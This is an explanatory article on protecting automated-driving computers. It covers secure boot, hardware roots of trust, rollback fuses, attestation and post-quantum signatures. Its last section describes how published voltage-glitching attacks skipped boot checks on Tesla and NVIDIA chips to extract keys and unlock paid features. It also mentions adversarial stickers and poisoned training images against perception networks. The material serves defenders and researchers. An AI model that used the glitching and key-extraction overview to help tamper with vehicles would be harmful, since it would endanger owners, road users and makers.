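# Securing a car's AI driving computer: secure boot, hardware roots of trust and runtime monitoring of learned models

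## What in a car that drives by learned models needs protecting, and from whom?

A driving computer runs a car's software for driver assistance or automated driving. In recent cars, much of that software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on recorded examples instead of writing line by line. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network computes from a camera image. The computer uses the results to steer and brake, with or without a driver supervising. Securing it means stopping attackers from changing the software it runs, copying the software and data it stores, or feeding it images that its networks misread.

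Many people now depend on such computers. At Tesla's 2026 annual meeting, chief executive Elon Musk said that 1.7 million customers pay for Full Self-Driving, the company's automation package (MarketBeat, *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, 2026). Cars with the same hardware tend to run the same software, so a flaw found in one is probably present in most of the others.

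### The parts of a driving computer

*Glitching AP4*, a set of conference slides by the security researchers Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, gives one of the more detailed public descriptions of such a computer. They took apart and broke into Tesla's Hardware 4, a board that dates from 2023 and that Tesla also calls AI4. New Teslas still use it. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) reported that Musk wants to keep it in the cars and use the next chip in the company's humanoid robot. Any weakness in the board's hardware will therefore be on the road for years.

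The board carries two copies of a chip that Tesla designed. Each has twenty general-purpose processor cores, two graphics processors and a neural accelerator, a circuit that does little except multiply and add, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the chip at more than 216 trillion operations per second (TOPS), three times its predecessor's figure. It has 16 gigabytes of working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and 64 gigabytes of encrypted storage. A separate, much smaller flash memory holds early start-up programs. The chip also contains a small processor for safety functions and another, usually called a hardware security module (HSM), that handles keys and performs cryptography.

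The computer's connections also need protecting. Cameras plug straight into the board. The computer is linked to the rest of the car, including the infotainment unit, the steering and the brakes, by Ethernet and the CAN bus, a shared network over which a car's control units exchange short messages. It also connects to Tesla's servers over the internet, and each side proves its identity with a key. Tesla sends new weights over this connection, and driving data from millions of cars go back to the company's AI team, as Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* notes.

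Other makers build to a similar plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* describes a ready-made platform with two of the company's Thor chips and a standard set of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), ultrasonic and in-cabin sensors. The American electric-car maker Rivian has designed its own chip, rated at 1,600 TOPS, for a computer that should process 5 billion pixels a second, according to Fortune (2025). *AI褪去“炫技”标签,车企竞争迈入务实新周期* (林, 2026) reports that at the 2026 Beijing motor show Li Auto claimed 2,560 TOPS for one of its cars and XPeng claimed 3,000 for one of its own. These are the makers' own figures, and Rivian's is a "sparse" count, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero, so they are a poor basis for ranking the computers.

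### From a camera frame to the brakes

A camera frame showing a pedestrian stepping off the kerb passes through several stages between the lens and the brakes, and someone could interfere at each one.

1. Light from the street reaches the lens. Anyone who can put a sticker, an odd object or a lamp into the scene has changed the input without touching the car.
2. The camera turns the light into numbers and sends them down a cable to the board. A person with access to the camera or the cable could insert other images or hold back the real ones.
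3. The processor puts the frame into working memory and corrects it with calibration data, which record where each camera sits and which way it points. If someone alters the calibration, the picture still looks normal but the pedestrian ends up in the wrong place.
4. The accelerator loads the weights and applies them to the frame. Altered weights make it compute something else, perhaps only when the image contains a mark that the attacker chose.
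5. The network produces its output. In a conventional design this is a list of detected objects, or a map that labels each part of the image as road, car or person. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models go further and turn video from several cameras directly into a path for the car, along with a written trace of the reasoning. Malicious software with enough privileges could change the output in memory, or just delay it. At 100 km/h the car covers about 14 metres in half a second.
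6. Planning software chooses to brake, within limits that its configuration sets. Someone who can edit the configuration can move those limits.
7. The braking request travels over the car's network to the unit that controls the brakes. In its basic form the CAN bus carries no proof of who sent a message, so another device on the same wires can send a false one.

Suriyanarayanan and Iacob (2026), in *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle*, follow much the same route, from the sensors through the units that combine their data and the AI processors to the controllers of steering and brakes. They propose hardware that encrypts and authenticates the traffic on each link. This would address much of what can go wrong on the cables, but it would not protect against a doctored street sign, because the camera's picture of that sign would be encrypted and delivered like any other.

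### What is worth protecting

Some of the things in a driving computer need to be kept secret, others only need to be kept correct, and a few need both. The difference matters because encryption stops people from reading something but does not by itself stop them from replacing it.

| Asset | If an outsider reads it | If an outsider alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code, the first programs to run at power-up | Flaws become easier to find | The attacker controls everything that starts afterwards |
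| Keys | The attacker can pose as the car to the maker's servers, or decrypt what the keys protect | The computer may accept software from someone other than the maker |
| Weights | A rival gets the model without paying for the training, and an attacker can study it for weak spots | The model misreads what the attacker wants it to misread |
| Configuration and calibration | Little harm in most cases | Disabled functions switch on, or objects appear in the wrong place |
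| Sensor data | Images of the street and the cabin leak | Objects vanish or appear |
| Model outputs | Little harm in most cases | The car brakes for nothing, or fails to brake |
| Recorded trips | Someone learns where the car went and who was in view | Crash investigators lose evidence, and the maker may train on false data |

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives a narrower list, for camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. It lists six assets: the sensor data, the network's behaviour, its outputs, the environment in which it runs, its configuration and calibration, and the pipeline that trains and updates it. The list omits keys and recorded trips, which makes sense for a study of how perception fails. The training pipeline belongs on any full list, even though it is in the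 maker's data centre and not in the car.

No car maker appears to have used customers' parked cars as shared AI computing capacity. Musk said in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, that any Tesla with the AI4 board could "do office work for you when not driving", but in October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *EV charging company plans to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in pods* still described a computing fleet of idle Teslas as a proposal. Such a fleet would add strangers' data and models to the assets that need protecting, along with the car's report of how much work it can do. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026), a study on simulated traffic in Rome, includes a rule against cars that offer more computing than they deliver.

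### Who might attack

Owners have lawful access to the car every night, and many would like functions they haven't paid for. NVIDIA advertises that its platform can gain higher levels of automation through software updates, without new hardware. An owner's car may therefore already contain the expensive hardware for a function that only software keeps off. Kühnapfel and colleagues gave rumours of a hidden "Elon mode" as one reason for looking inside the Tesla board. After a crash, an owner might also want to delete a recording, or to obtain one that the maker would rather withhold.

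A thief, or a rival firm that has bought a wreck, can put the board on a bench and work on it for as long as they like. They can read the memory chips, listen to the traffic between components and try fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip, for instance through its supply voltage, to cause a useful error. Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked a Tesla board this way. They conclude that an attacker can extract the key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers and the key that encrypts the weights, though the chip's own root key seems to be safe. They point out that the same access lets outsiders investigate accidents and check for breaches of privacy. A maker that blocks thieves also blocks these investigations, and the researchers expect this to happen soon.

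The remote intruder has no such access to the hardware and must exploit a software flaw to get in through the mobile connection, the infotainment unit or the maker's servers. A single flaw that works over the network may open thousands of cars at about the same time, whereas examining a board on a bench exposes the secrets of only one car.

Suppliers are hard to guard against because they act before the maker approves anything. If a camera's software or a batch of training images arrives tampered with and nobody notices, the maker will put a valid signature on a compromised product. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the poisoning of training images as highly feasible because they consider it easy to inject malicious ones. That looks too pessimistic for a company such as Tesla, which trains on recordings from its own cars, but the risk is greater for a maker that buys data or sends it out for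 labelling.

Finally, some attackers never touch the computer and only place something by the road or on another vehicle. In one scenario from Pavlitska and colleagues, a sticker on a vehicle causes the network to report an empty road. They rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close. In another scenario, flickering lights change the scene so fast that the perception system can't keep up.

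These people can also help one another. Weights that someone extracts on a bench make it easier to design a sticker that fools the model, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list research into such attacks among the uses of their access. Keeping the weights secret therefore has some value for safety as well as for the maker's profits, though it would be unwise to rely on secrecy.

### Accident and attack

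Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidental failure and "security" to mean protection against deliberate attack. The car industry has a separate procedure for assessing each. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers grade how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure could do so, and whether the driver could still recover. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), they grade how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is.

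The important difference between safety and security is how each treats frequency. A situation that arises by chance once in ten million kilometres may be tolerable, but an attacker who knows about it can cause it every morning at the same junction. Duplicate hardware, a standard safety measure, has a similar limit. A second chip protects well against the first one failing, but if both run the same weights on the same image of an attacker's sticker, both will make the same mistake.

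Learned models make safety and security harder to achieve and harder to tell apart. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find and correct a broken part or a mistake in the code. A neural network can misread a scene even when its code is intact and its weights are unchanged since training. The cause may be an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike anything in the training data, such as a lorry lying on its side. It may also be an adversarial input, which somebody altered on purpose to produce the error. The image itself may not show whether anyone meant harm.

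Pavlitska and colleagues apply both procedures, for safety and for security, to five weaknesses of neural networks. They rate poor robustness, a network's tendency to change its answer when the image changes slightly, as serious for both, because an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity that causes accidental errors. Slow computation can delay braking without any attack, but an attacker can also cause the delay. For implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, they rate the safety impact as relatively low, partly because a driver may be able to regain control, but the security risk as higher, because an attacker could cause such outputs deliberately. They say they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on records of incidents. Their matching of each failure with an attack is probably more useful than the ratings.

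### Approved, unaltered, acceptable

Anyone who wants to rely on a driving computer has three things to establish, and each takes a different kind of evidence.

Cryptography works well for checking that software is approved. The maker signs its programs, and in secure boot the computer verifies each program's signature before running it. These checks start from a root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. The computer can also send the maker an attestation, a signed statement of which software it started.

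Checking the car's software at eight in the morning doesn't show that it is still unaltered at nine. In between, an intruder may have exploited a flaw in a properly signed program and changed it in memory, or edited a settings file that the signature never covered. Establishing that nothing has changed requires protecting memory, storage and messages while the car is running.

Checking whether the model is behaving acceptably on a given input requires a runtime monitor, a component that judges, while the car drives, whether the model's input, internal state or output can be trusted. A signature can't show this. A signature check gives a yes or no, but the monitor's results are estimates, with false alarms and misses.

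Any combination of answers is possible. If a bench attacker runs a program that copies the weights, the computer is running unapproved software, yet the car may drive faultlessly while the program runs. A model trained on poisoned images can carry the maker's genuine signature, stay unaltered for the life of the car, and misread only the sign the poisoner chose.

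## How does secure boot establish what the driving computer runs?

Secure boot begins with code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. That code checks the first program in storage before running it, the first program checks the second, and so on until the operating system is running. The starting code has to be unchangeable because no earlier program checks it, so a fake could go undetected.

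### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-512, a common hash function, produces 512 bits whether the file is one line of settings or several gigabytes of software. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two files' hashes is therefore almost as good as comparing the files.

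Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who made the file. To show that, the maker needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every car. ODonough (2025) describes the usual procedure in *Secure Boot*, a set of slides from the chip company Qualcomm. The maker hashes a program's header, code and data together and signs the hash with the private key. The car later computes the hash from its own copy of the program and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if someone has altered the program, because the hash will be different, or if someone has signed a new program with their own key, because that key doesn't correspond to the maker's public key.

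An attacker who replaced the public key could make the car accept anything they signed, so much of secure boot is about preventing that replacement. Reading the key doesn't help an attacker.

### From ROM to the operating system

The names differ between makers, but the order of events is much the same.

1. The processor starts with code in read-only memory (ROM), which is part of the chip's circuitry. No update can alter this code, so any mistake in it is permanent.
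2. The ROM code reads the maker's root certificate, a small file containing a public key, from ordinary flash memory. It hashes the certificate and compares the result with a hash that the factory fixed in the chip, typically by burning fuses, which are tiny elements that nobody can restore.
3. The root key verifies a second certificate, which contains another public key, and there may be a third. The last key in the line is the one with which the maker signs software.
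4. The ROM code uses that key to verify the first loader, and then runs it.
5. The first loader sets up more of the hardware and verifies the next loader, which does the same for the operating system.

Storing only the certificate's hash in the chip saves space, and the certificate can sit in cheap flash memory. If someone replaces the certificate, its hash no longer matches the one in the chip.

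*Secure boot*, by QNX, the company behind a widely used operating system for cars, explains the purpose of the intermediate keys. In one of its schemes, the chip's maker holds the root key and uses it to sign a separate key for the company that builds the device. This second key needs no protected memory in the device, because the root key's signature shows that it is genuine. If somebody steals the private half of the second key, the companies may be able to replace that key, depending on the chip. The drawback is that the chip's maker has to sign every new key.

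According to NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*, two small processors inside the company's driving chips run the ROM code and load a configuration table, which they check with SHA-512. The table specifies where the next programs are located and which public key to use. On production boards, the table must also carry a valid signature, and the hash of the public key must match the fuses. These two requirements depend on a security fuse, so a chip that supports secure boot might not enforce them if the factory did not set that fuse.

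The same chips can store up to four complete sets of boot software. If one set fails, the chip resets and tries another, which is useful when an update goes wrong halfway.

NVIDIA also sells Thor, its current driving chip, in a version called Jetson for robots and other machines. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File*, written for that version, advises customers to generate sixteen signing keys at the start. The customer's tools hash each public key, join the sixteen hashes and hash the result. The final hash, stored in the chip, covers all sixteen keys, so a customer who has to retire a stolen key can switch to another of the sixteen without changing the stored hash.

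### The start-up of Tesla's Hardware 4

Kühnapfel and colleagues reconstructed this sequence for Tesla's current board by reading its flash memory and recording the traffic between the flash and the chip. Four of the chip's processors are relevant here: the security processor (labelled SSS in the slides), the safety processor (SGK), one labelled VEH, and the main group of general-purpose cores.

The small flash chip holds two copies of everything, presumably so that a failed update can't disable the board. Each copy begins with the root certificate, a revocation list and the first loader for the security processor. A small file system follows, containing the later loaders, the Linux kernel and the software for the satellite positioning receiver and the Ethernet switch.

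At power-up, the security processor starts first. Its ROM code loads the root certificate, hashes it and compares the hash with the one stored in the chip. If they differ, startup stops with an error. If they match, the root certificate verifies an issuing authority's certificate, which verifies a firmware-signing certificate, which verifies the first loader. That loader then loads and verifies a second loader for the same processor.

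From there the chain of checks extends to the other processors. The safety processor, VEH and the main cores each have their own loader. On the main cores, the loader is followed by coreboot, an open-source start-up program, and then Linux. The large processor that runs the operating system therefore depends on a much smaller one that started before it. Kühnapfel and colleagues traced the recovery start-up, in which the main cores run a small version of Linux from the flash chip instead of the full system from the 64-gigabyte store.

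Each signed file contains its length, a hash and a signature made with ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. The flash also holds simple checksums, which detect worn-out memory cells but don't stop an attacker, who can recompute them after changing the data. A table of contents in the file system lists a hash for each file. If Tesla signs that table, which would be the sensible design, the signature also prevents anyone from combining genuine files from different releases.

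Every later step relies on comparing the root certificate with the stored hash, so Kühnapfel and colleagues aimed their voltage attack at that comparison.

### Keeping out software that was once approved

If version 8 of a loader fixes a flaw in version 7, the signature on version 7 remains mathematically valid. A thief who can write to the flash chip could therefore reinstall version 7, pass every check described so far and then exploit the flaw.

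A revocation list helps in a related case, when a private key leaks. It names certificates that the computer must no longer accept even though their signatures are correct. Hardware 4's security processor reads such a list from flash soon after it reads the root certificate. But an attacker who can write to the flash can restore an older version of the list, so the list needs rollback protection as much as the software does.

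The usual protection is a version number in the chip that can only rise. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes storing this number in fuses, where software can change each bit from 0 to 1 but nothing can change it back. At start-up the computer compares the software's version number with the number in the fuses. In the example above, the maker would first install version 8 and then burn the fuses to 8. The old loader still has a valid signature, but the computer rejects it because its version number, 7, is less than 8.

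NVIDIA calls its mechanism ratcheting. According to NVIDIA, the loader compares the numbers before it starts one of the company's own programs, and the program compares them again once it is running. The minimum is the sum of the values in two sets of fuses, one for NVIDIA and one for the manufacturer using the chip, so either company can raise it. DriveOS 7.0, NVIDIA's operating software for driving computers, extends the check to the file system, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). Otherwise, a computer could run a current kernel with old applications and still have the flaws in those applications.

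Burning the fuses is permanent, so if version 8 turns out to have a serious fault of its own, cars that have raised the minimum version can't return to version 7. The maker must also update the backup copy of the boot software to version 8 before burning the fuses, or the computer will reject the backup when it's needed. A careful maker will wait until version 8 has proved reliable, but during that wait an attacker can still install version 7.

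### Where cars keep their keys

All this requires hardware to store keys and do the checking. Cars contain several kinds, because a seat controller and a driving computer have very different budgets.

The most basic hardware root of trust is the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), a small block that chip makers add to a microcontroller. *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2021), from the car industry's software standards partnership AUTOSAR, reproduces a design that dates from the 2000s. The block stores keys out of reach of the main processor's software and encrypts with AES-128, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. For secure boot, it computes a message authentication code (a kind of hash that depends on a secret key) over the first loader and compares it with a stored value.

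If the check fails, a SHE block must lock the keys that the designer marked for this, but blocking the software from starting is optional. Altered software may therefore run, though it can't use those keys. The specification also doesn't require resistance to physical attack. ODonough points out that in any system with shared secret keys, someone who extracts the key from one device can use it against every other device with the same key. NXP documents a SHE-compatible module for its S32K1 microcontrollers, which are made for the ordinary control units that a driving computer has to communicate with.

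A European research project called EVITA designed a more capable family of hardware security modules. Apvrille, El Khayari and colleagues (2010), in *Secure Automotive On-Board Electronics Network Architecture*, describe three sizes:

- The light module protects traffic with sensors and actuators and needs little more than an encryption engine.
- The medium module protects traffic between control units. It has its own processor and memory, but it must do public-key cryptography slowly, in software.
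- The full module protects communication with other cars and the roadside. It adds dedicated circuits for public-key signatures, because a car in traffic may have to verify many of them quickly.

The industry still uses these classes, and they appear in GlobalPlatform's *Extension of HSM capabilities with Secure Elements* (2025). The same slides put central computers and driver-assistance units in a different group. These computers run on large processors with a trusted execution environment, a mode that separates sensitive software and its memory from the ordinary operating system. A trusted execution environment needs no extra chip, but the sensitive software shares its processor with all the other software.

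Large driving chips now tend to include separate security processors on the same silicon, such as Tesla's SSS. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Boot Flow* describes a security processor on Thor whose ROM holds the keys for authenticating both NVIDIA's software and the customer's. A second processor on Thor, of nearly the same design, authenticates messages and cameras and follows SAE J3101, an American recommendation for security hardware in vehicles.

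Chip companies that don't design their own security processor can buy a design. Rambus sells one for use with Zena, Arm's package of ready-made circuit designs for car computers. The processor runs two copies of its core in step and compares them to catch faults. Rambus reports that Telechips already uses it in chips for driver assistance and infotainment. Texas Instruments' *Security and Functional Safety* (2026) lists secure boot, trusted execution environments and encrypted storage for the company's TDA line of driver-assistance processors. The Rambus and Texas Instruments sources are both sales documents, and neither reports how the hardware performed under attack.

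A trusted platform module (TPM), common in office laptops, is usually a separate chip. It stores keys and start-up records in a tamper-resistant package, and AUTOSAR mentions it, along with smart cards, as an example of the higher security that SHE isn't designed to provide. A separate chip is vulnerable because it exchanges messages with the main processor over wires on the board, where someone with physical access can read or interfere with them unless the designers encrypt the traffic.

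Suriyanarayanan and Iacob propose deriving a key from the chip's memory cells instead of storing one. When ordinary SRAM cells receive power, each settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing variations make most cells settle at the same value every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip. A circuit can correct the few cells that vary and derive a key from the rest, so someone who opens an unpowered chip finds no key to read. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function (PUF). While the chip is running, the derived key is present in its circuits and needs the same protection as any other key.

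| Hardware | What it mainly protects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SHE block | A few secret keys and a small first loader | The standard requires no physical resistance |
| EVITA modules | Keys and messages between control units, sensors and other cars | Only the full size has fast public-key circuits |
| Security processor on the main chip | The whole start-up chain and the computer's keys | Shares the chip with the processors it guards |
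| Separate TPM | Keys and start-up records | Wires to the main chip are accessible |
| PUF | A key while the power is off | The key reappears when the chip runs |

Of these, the on-chip security processor seems the best foundation for a driving computer, mainly because it can start first and hold back the main cores until the checks are done. A PUF could supply the processor's root key, so designers can use both.

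### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot stops unapproved software on the spot, but the maker, hundreds of kilometres away, learns nothing from it. Measured boot fills that gap. Before each program runs, the one before it computes its hash and adds it to a record in protected hardware:

new record = H(old record || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The record starts at a known value, usually zero. After the first loader it is H(0 || H(loader 1)). The computer then joins this result to the hash of the second loader, hashes the pair, and repeats the step for each later program. The record stays the same length however many programs are added.

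Software can add to the record but can't set it to a value of its choice. Suppose an attacker has altered the second loader. The first loader records the altered version before running it. To hide the change, the altered loader would have to find an entry that returns the record to its expected value, which would mean defeating the hash function. Swapping the order of two programs also changes the record.

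The argument depends on the first entry being accurate, so the code that makes it has to be part of the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group, which develops the TPM standard, calls this code the core root of trust for measurement, and AUTOSAR likens the code that SHE adds to the boot ROM to this core root. However, SHE compares its result with a stored value immediately, while a measured boot leaves the evaluation for later.

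Attestation makes the record useful at a distance:

1. The maker's server sends the car a random number that it has never used before.
2. The car's protected hardware signs the random number and the record together, with a key that the main software can't read.
3. The car returns the signature, along with a list of the hashes of everything it started.
4. The server checks the signature, recalculates the record from the list and compares each hash with those of its released software.

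The random number prevents a compromised car from replaying an old answer. If every hash matches a known version, the server can identify the versions the car started. If one hash is unfamiliar, the server can identify which program to investigate, and the maker can withhold new keys or software from that car.

The identity check between a Hardware 4 board and Tesla's servers is weaker. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that the security processor makes the board's signatures when the other processors request them. A signature identifies the board, but it doesn't show what software the board runs unless it also covers a record of the start-up. The researchers could also extract the board's key, so a signature made with that key no longer proves that the board made it. Attestation has the same weakness, because anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign a record of a correct start-up for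 a car that runs other software.

The record can also be used inside the car, without a server. In the EVITA design, the hardware module can make the use of a key depend on the computer's state. A control unit that started unfamiliar software would then be unable to authenticate its messages to the brakes. This suits a car, which may have no connection in a tunnel or an underground garage.

### Checking four gigabytes before the car can move

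ODonough says customers expect to press the start button, select D and go. He adds that some control units can't do anything until another is running, so a delay in one holds up the others.

A driving computer that can hash 1 gigabyte per second would take 4 seconds to hash 4 gigabytes of software and weights. Verifying the signature would add very little time, because the calculation uses only the hash. At the same rate, checking the whole 64-gigabyte store of a Hardware 4 board would take over a minute. The SHE specification requires a check of at most 128 kilobytes in 10 milliseconds, or roughly 13 megabytes per second. Hardware that only just met this requirement would need about five minutes for 4 gigabytes, so it could protect a small loader but hardly a neural network.

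One compromise is to start the software while the check is still running. SHE allows this on suitable microcontrollers, and NXP offers a parallel mode alongside two sequential ones. The protected keys stay locked until the check succeeds, and an interrupted check counts as a failure. The check doesn't delay startup, but the car briefly runs unverified software. If that software can reach a CAN bus whose messages need no authentication, it can send messages even while the keys are locked.

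Another method is to check each part only when the computer reads it. The maker divides the 4 gigabytes into about a million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a new block, which the maker also hashes. After three rounds of this, a single hash remains, and the maker signs it. At start-up the computer verifies that one signature. Whenever it then reads a block, it hashes the block and checks the result against the hashes above it, up to the signed one. It keeps the upper levels in memory so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. Linux includes this method as dm-verity. It saves a lot of time for programs that the car seldom opens, but much less for the weights, since the network needs practically all of them before the car can drive itself.

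A driving computer can also wake from sleep instead of booting. DriveOS supports a sleep state in which the working memory keeps its power and contents, so the software is already loaded when the computer wakes. The computer doesn't check that software again, and any changes an intruder made in memory remain. AUTOSAR's *List of known Issues of Secure Hardware Extensions* (2024) addresses a version of this problem. Whenever the processor, a memory or the SHE block enters a power-saving mode, the block must clear the flag that records a successful secure boot, so that waking up doesn't count as a verified start.

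One remedy is to load less software. NVIDIA made the libraries in DriveOS 7.0 smaller to meet its targets for loading time, and its *Production Deployment* guide to a later version has a chapter on measuring and improving start-up time. A maker can also let the driver-assistance functions start a few seconds after the car can be driven manually. That seems better than running them without checking them first, because few people need automated steering to leave a parking space.

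### Signatures that must last twenty years

RSA and ECDSA, the signature methods used in most current cars, depend on calculations that ordinary computers can't reverse in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have such a machine, but a car sold in 2026 may well still be on the road in 2045.

A large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA, which Hardware 4's boot files carry. Someone can record encrypted data today and decrypt it in twenty years, but a forged signature is useful only once the forger can make it, so no car is in danger from this now. A maker can update the operating system's cryptography but not the first signature check, which is in ROM. If the ROM code supports only ECDSA, every program it verifies directly will depend on ECDSA until the car is scrapped. Apvrille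 and colleagues specified a security lifetime of at least twenty years for their full module and gave 256-bit elliptic curves as the example for its signatures.

Quantum computers weaken hashes and AES much less than they weaken ECDSA, so one option is to build signatures from hashes alone, as XMSS does. An XMSS private key is in effect a large stock of one-time keys, and each signature uses one up. If the maker uses the same one-time key twice, an attacker may be able to forge signatures, so the signing office has to keep a reliable count and be careful when restoring the private key from a backup. This is manageable for a car maker, which signs a limited number of releases in a controlled place, but would be awkward for a web server. An XMSS signature takes a few kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA, but the difference is negligible next to the size of an operating system.

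DriveOS 7.0 can verify all boot images with XMSS, including those of the separate operating systems that run side by side on Thor. The Jetson documentation lists XMSS as one of four key types, next to RSA and two sizes of ECDSA, so a car with a Thor chip may still rely on an older method if its maker chose one. Rambus's security processor supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which the United States standardised in 2024 and which don't require the signer to keep a count. The maker of a driving computer that goes into production now has little excuse for leaving a quantum-resistant method out of the ROM, even if the computer doesn't use it at first.

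### What a passed check proves

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* states that secure boot aims to ensure the integrity, authenticity and confidentiality of firmware while the device starts. If the root of trust worked and the private key never leaked, a passed check proves that the holder of the right private key signed the software and that the software was unaltered when the computer loaded it. The document therefore overstates the protection when it claims that secure boot prevents unauthorised malware from compromising the system.

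The proof also covers only what the chain has checked. In the Jetson version of Thor, the checks that rest directly on the chip's fuses end at the bootloader, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* for the Jetson range, and later software has to continue them. If a maker extends the chain to the operating system but leaves the model's weights in an unsigned file, the computer will pass its start-up checks even if someone has replaced those weights.

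Signing the weights would close that gap, but the check still wouldn't test how well the network drives, because computing a signature doesn't involve running the network on any images.

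## Can someone holding the driving computer defeat its secure boot?

Yes, researchers connected with the Technical University of Berlin have defeated it on four chips Tesla has used in its cars, including both generations of the chip Tesla designed for driving. They briefly lowered a processor's supply voltage, which made it accept a program it should have rejected, without breaking any of the cryptography. This form of fault injection is called voltage glitching. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, put the price of the cheapest equipment for it at tens of dollars.

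### How a voltage dip defeats a comparison

A chip represents each bit as a voltage and reads any voltage above a threshold as a 1. If the supply dips while the processor is reading a 1, the voltage can fall below the threshold and the processor reads a 0, as van Gimst (2023) of the testing company Riscure explained at an industry forum. Low voltage also slows the transistors, so a circuit may not finish a calculation before the next clock tick. Instructions are made of bits too, so a dip may turn an instruction into one that does nothing, which has the same effect on the program as skipping the original.

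Suppose a start-up program compares two hashes and jumps to an error routine if they differ. The code for continuing normally often comes directly after the jump, so if the processor skips the jump, start-up continues as if the hashes matched.

An attacker gains most by causing this error in the ROM code. On Tesla's Hardware 4, the target is the check that compares the root certificate's hash with the one stored in the chip. The attacker replaces the certificate with their own and signs altered programs with matching keys. The check should fail, but one well-timed dip makes it pass. The attacker needs no further faults, because the false certificate verifies their first loader, which verifies the next program, and so on up to Linux.

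Most dips fail because they are too short to have an effect, so long that the chip resets or hangs, or don't coincide with the comparison. Attackers therefore automate a loop in which they start the chip, cause a dip, check for a sign of success and reset the chip if there is none. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, point out that the speed of this loop can matter more than the reliability of each attempt. A dip that works 1% of the time at 200 attempts a second succeeds about twice a second, while one that works 10% of the time at three attempts a second succeeds about once every three seconds.

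### The four Berlin attacks

Bittner and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2 on a development kit rather than in a car. Tesla used this chip in its Autopilot computers of 2016 and 2017, and Mercedes-Benz used it for infotainment. They found that the unprotected part of the boot ROM contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. The loader runs any program that arrives over a serial connection, without checking for a signature. The ROM code starts it only if fuses mark the chip as a test sample, and the chips that NVIDIA sells are not marked this way.

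The researchers aimed their voltage dips at the fuse check. Their first search took about eight hours and produced two successes. Once they knew the right moment, they could usually open the hidden loader in under two seconds. Programs loaded this way run with the highest privileges, so the researchers copied the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next program in the chain. NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed the weakness in the X2 and earlier chips. It said that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, but the researchers didn't test that claim in the paper.

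The group's next published target was the infotainment computer, which in newer Teslas has an AMD processor. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) wanted to log in with full privileges, which required changing the main file system. The Linux kernel would reject the changed file system, so they also needed a changed kernel. Tesla's loader would reject that kernel, and the program before it would reject a changed loader. They followed these checks back to the ROM of AMD's security processor, which compares AMD's root key with a stored hash. They couldn't alter the ROM, so they glitched the comparison.

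With full privileges, the researchers switched on rear seat heaters that Tesla had locked in software. A separate chip, the gateway, stores the list of paid functions, and its software at the time accepted this change without a signature. Tesla told them that the gateway software had required one since a 2022 release. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* goes beyond what the researchers demonstrated. Full control of the infotainment computer isn't enough to change an entry if the gateway requires a signature for it.

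Werling and colleagues also extracted secrets that matter more than the heaters. They obtained the credentials the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, and the keys to encrypted user data, including call logs, places visited and login cookies for Gmail and Spotify. Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023) noted that someone with the credentials can move a car's identity to another computer without Tesla's help. Werling and colleagues reported that Tesla was "relieved" that a single glitch doesn't take over the computer permanently, but did not comment on the extracted credentials.

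In December 2023 the group presented an attack on Autopilot Hardware 3, the first driving computer with Tesla's own chip. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the announcement of their talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, reports that they gained full privileges and could extract code, user data and the unique key that identifies the board to Tesla. Keysight's *Security Highlight* adds that they needed several months to tune the equipment and that encryption protected some of the data. Keysight calls the technique the most basic form of fault injection and is surprised that the chip has no protection against it. It also claims that any professional laboratory could do the same, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells test equipment.

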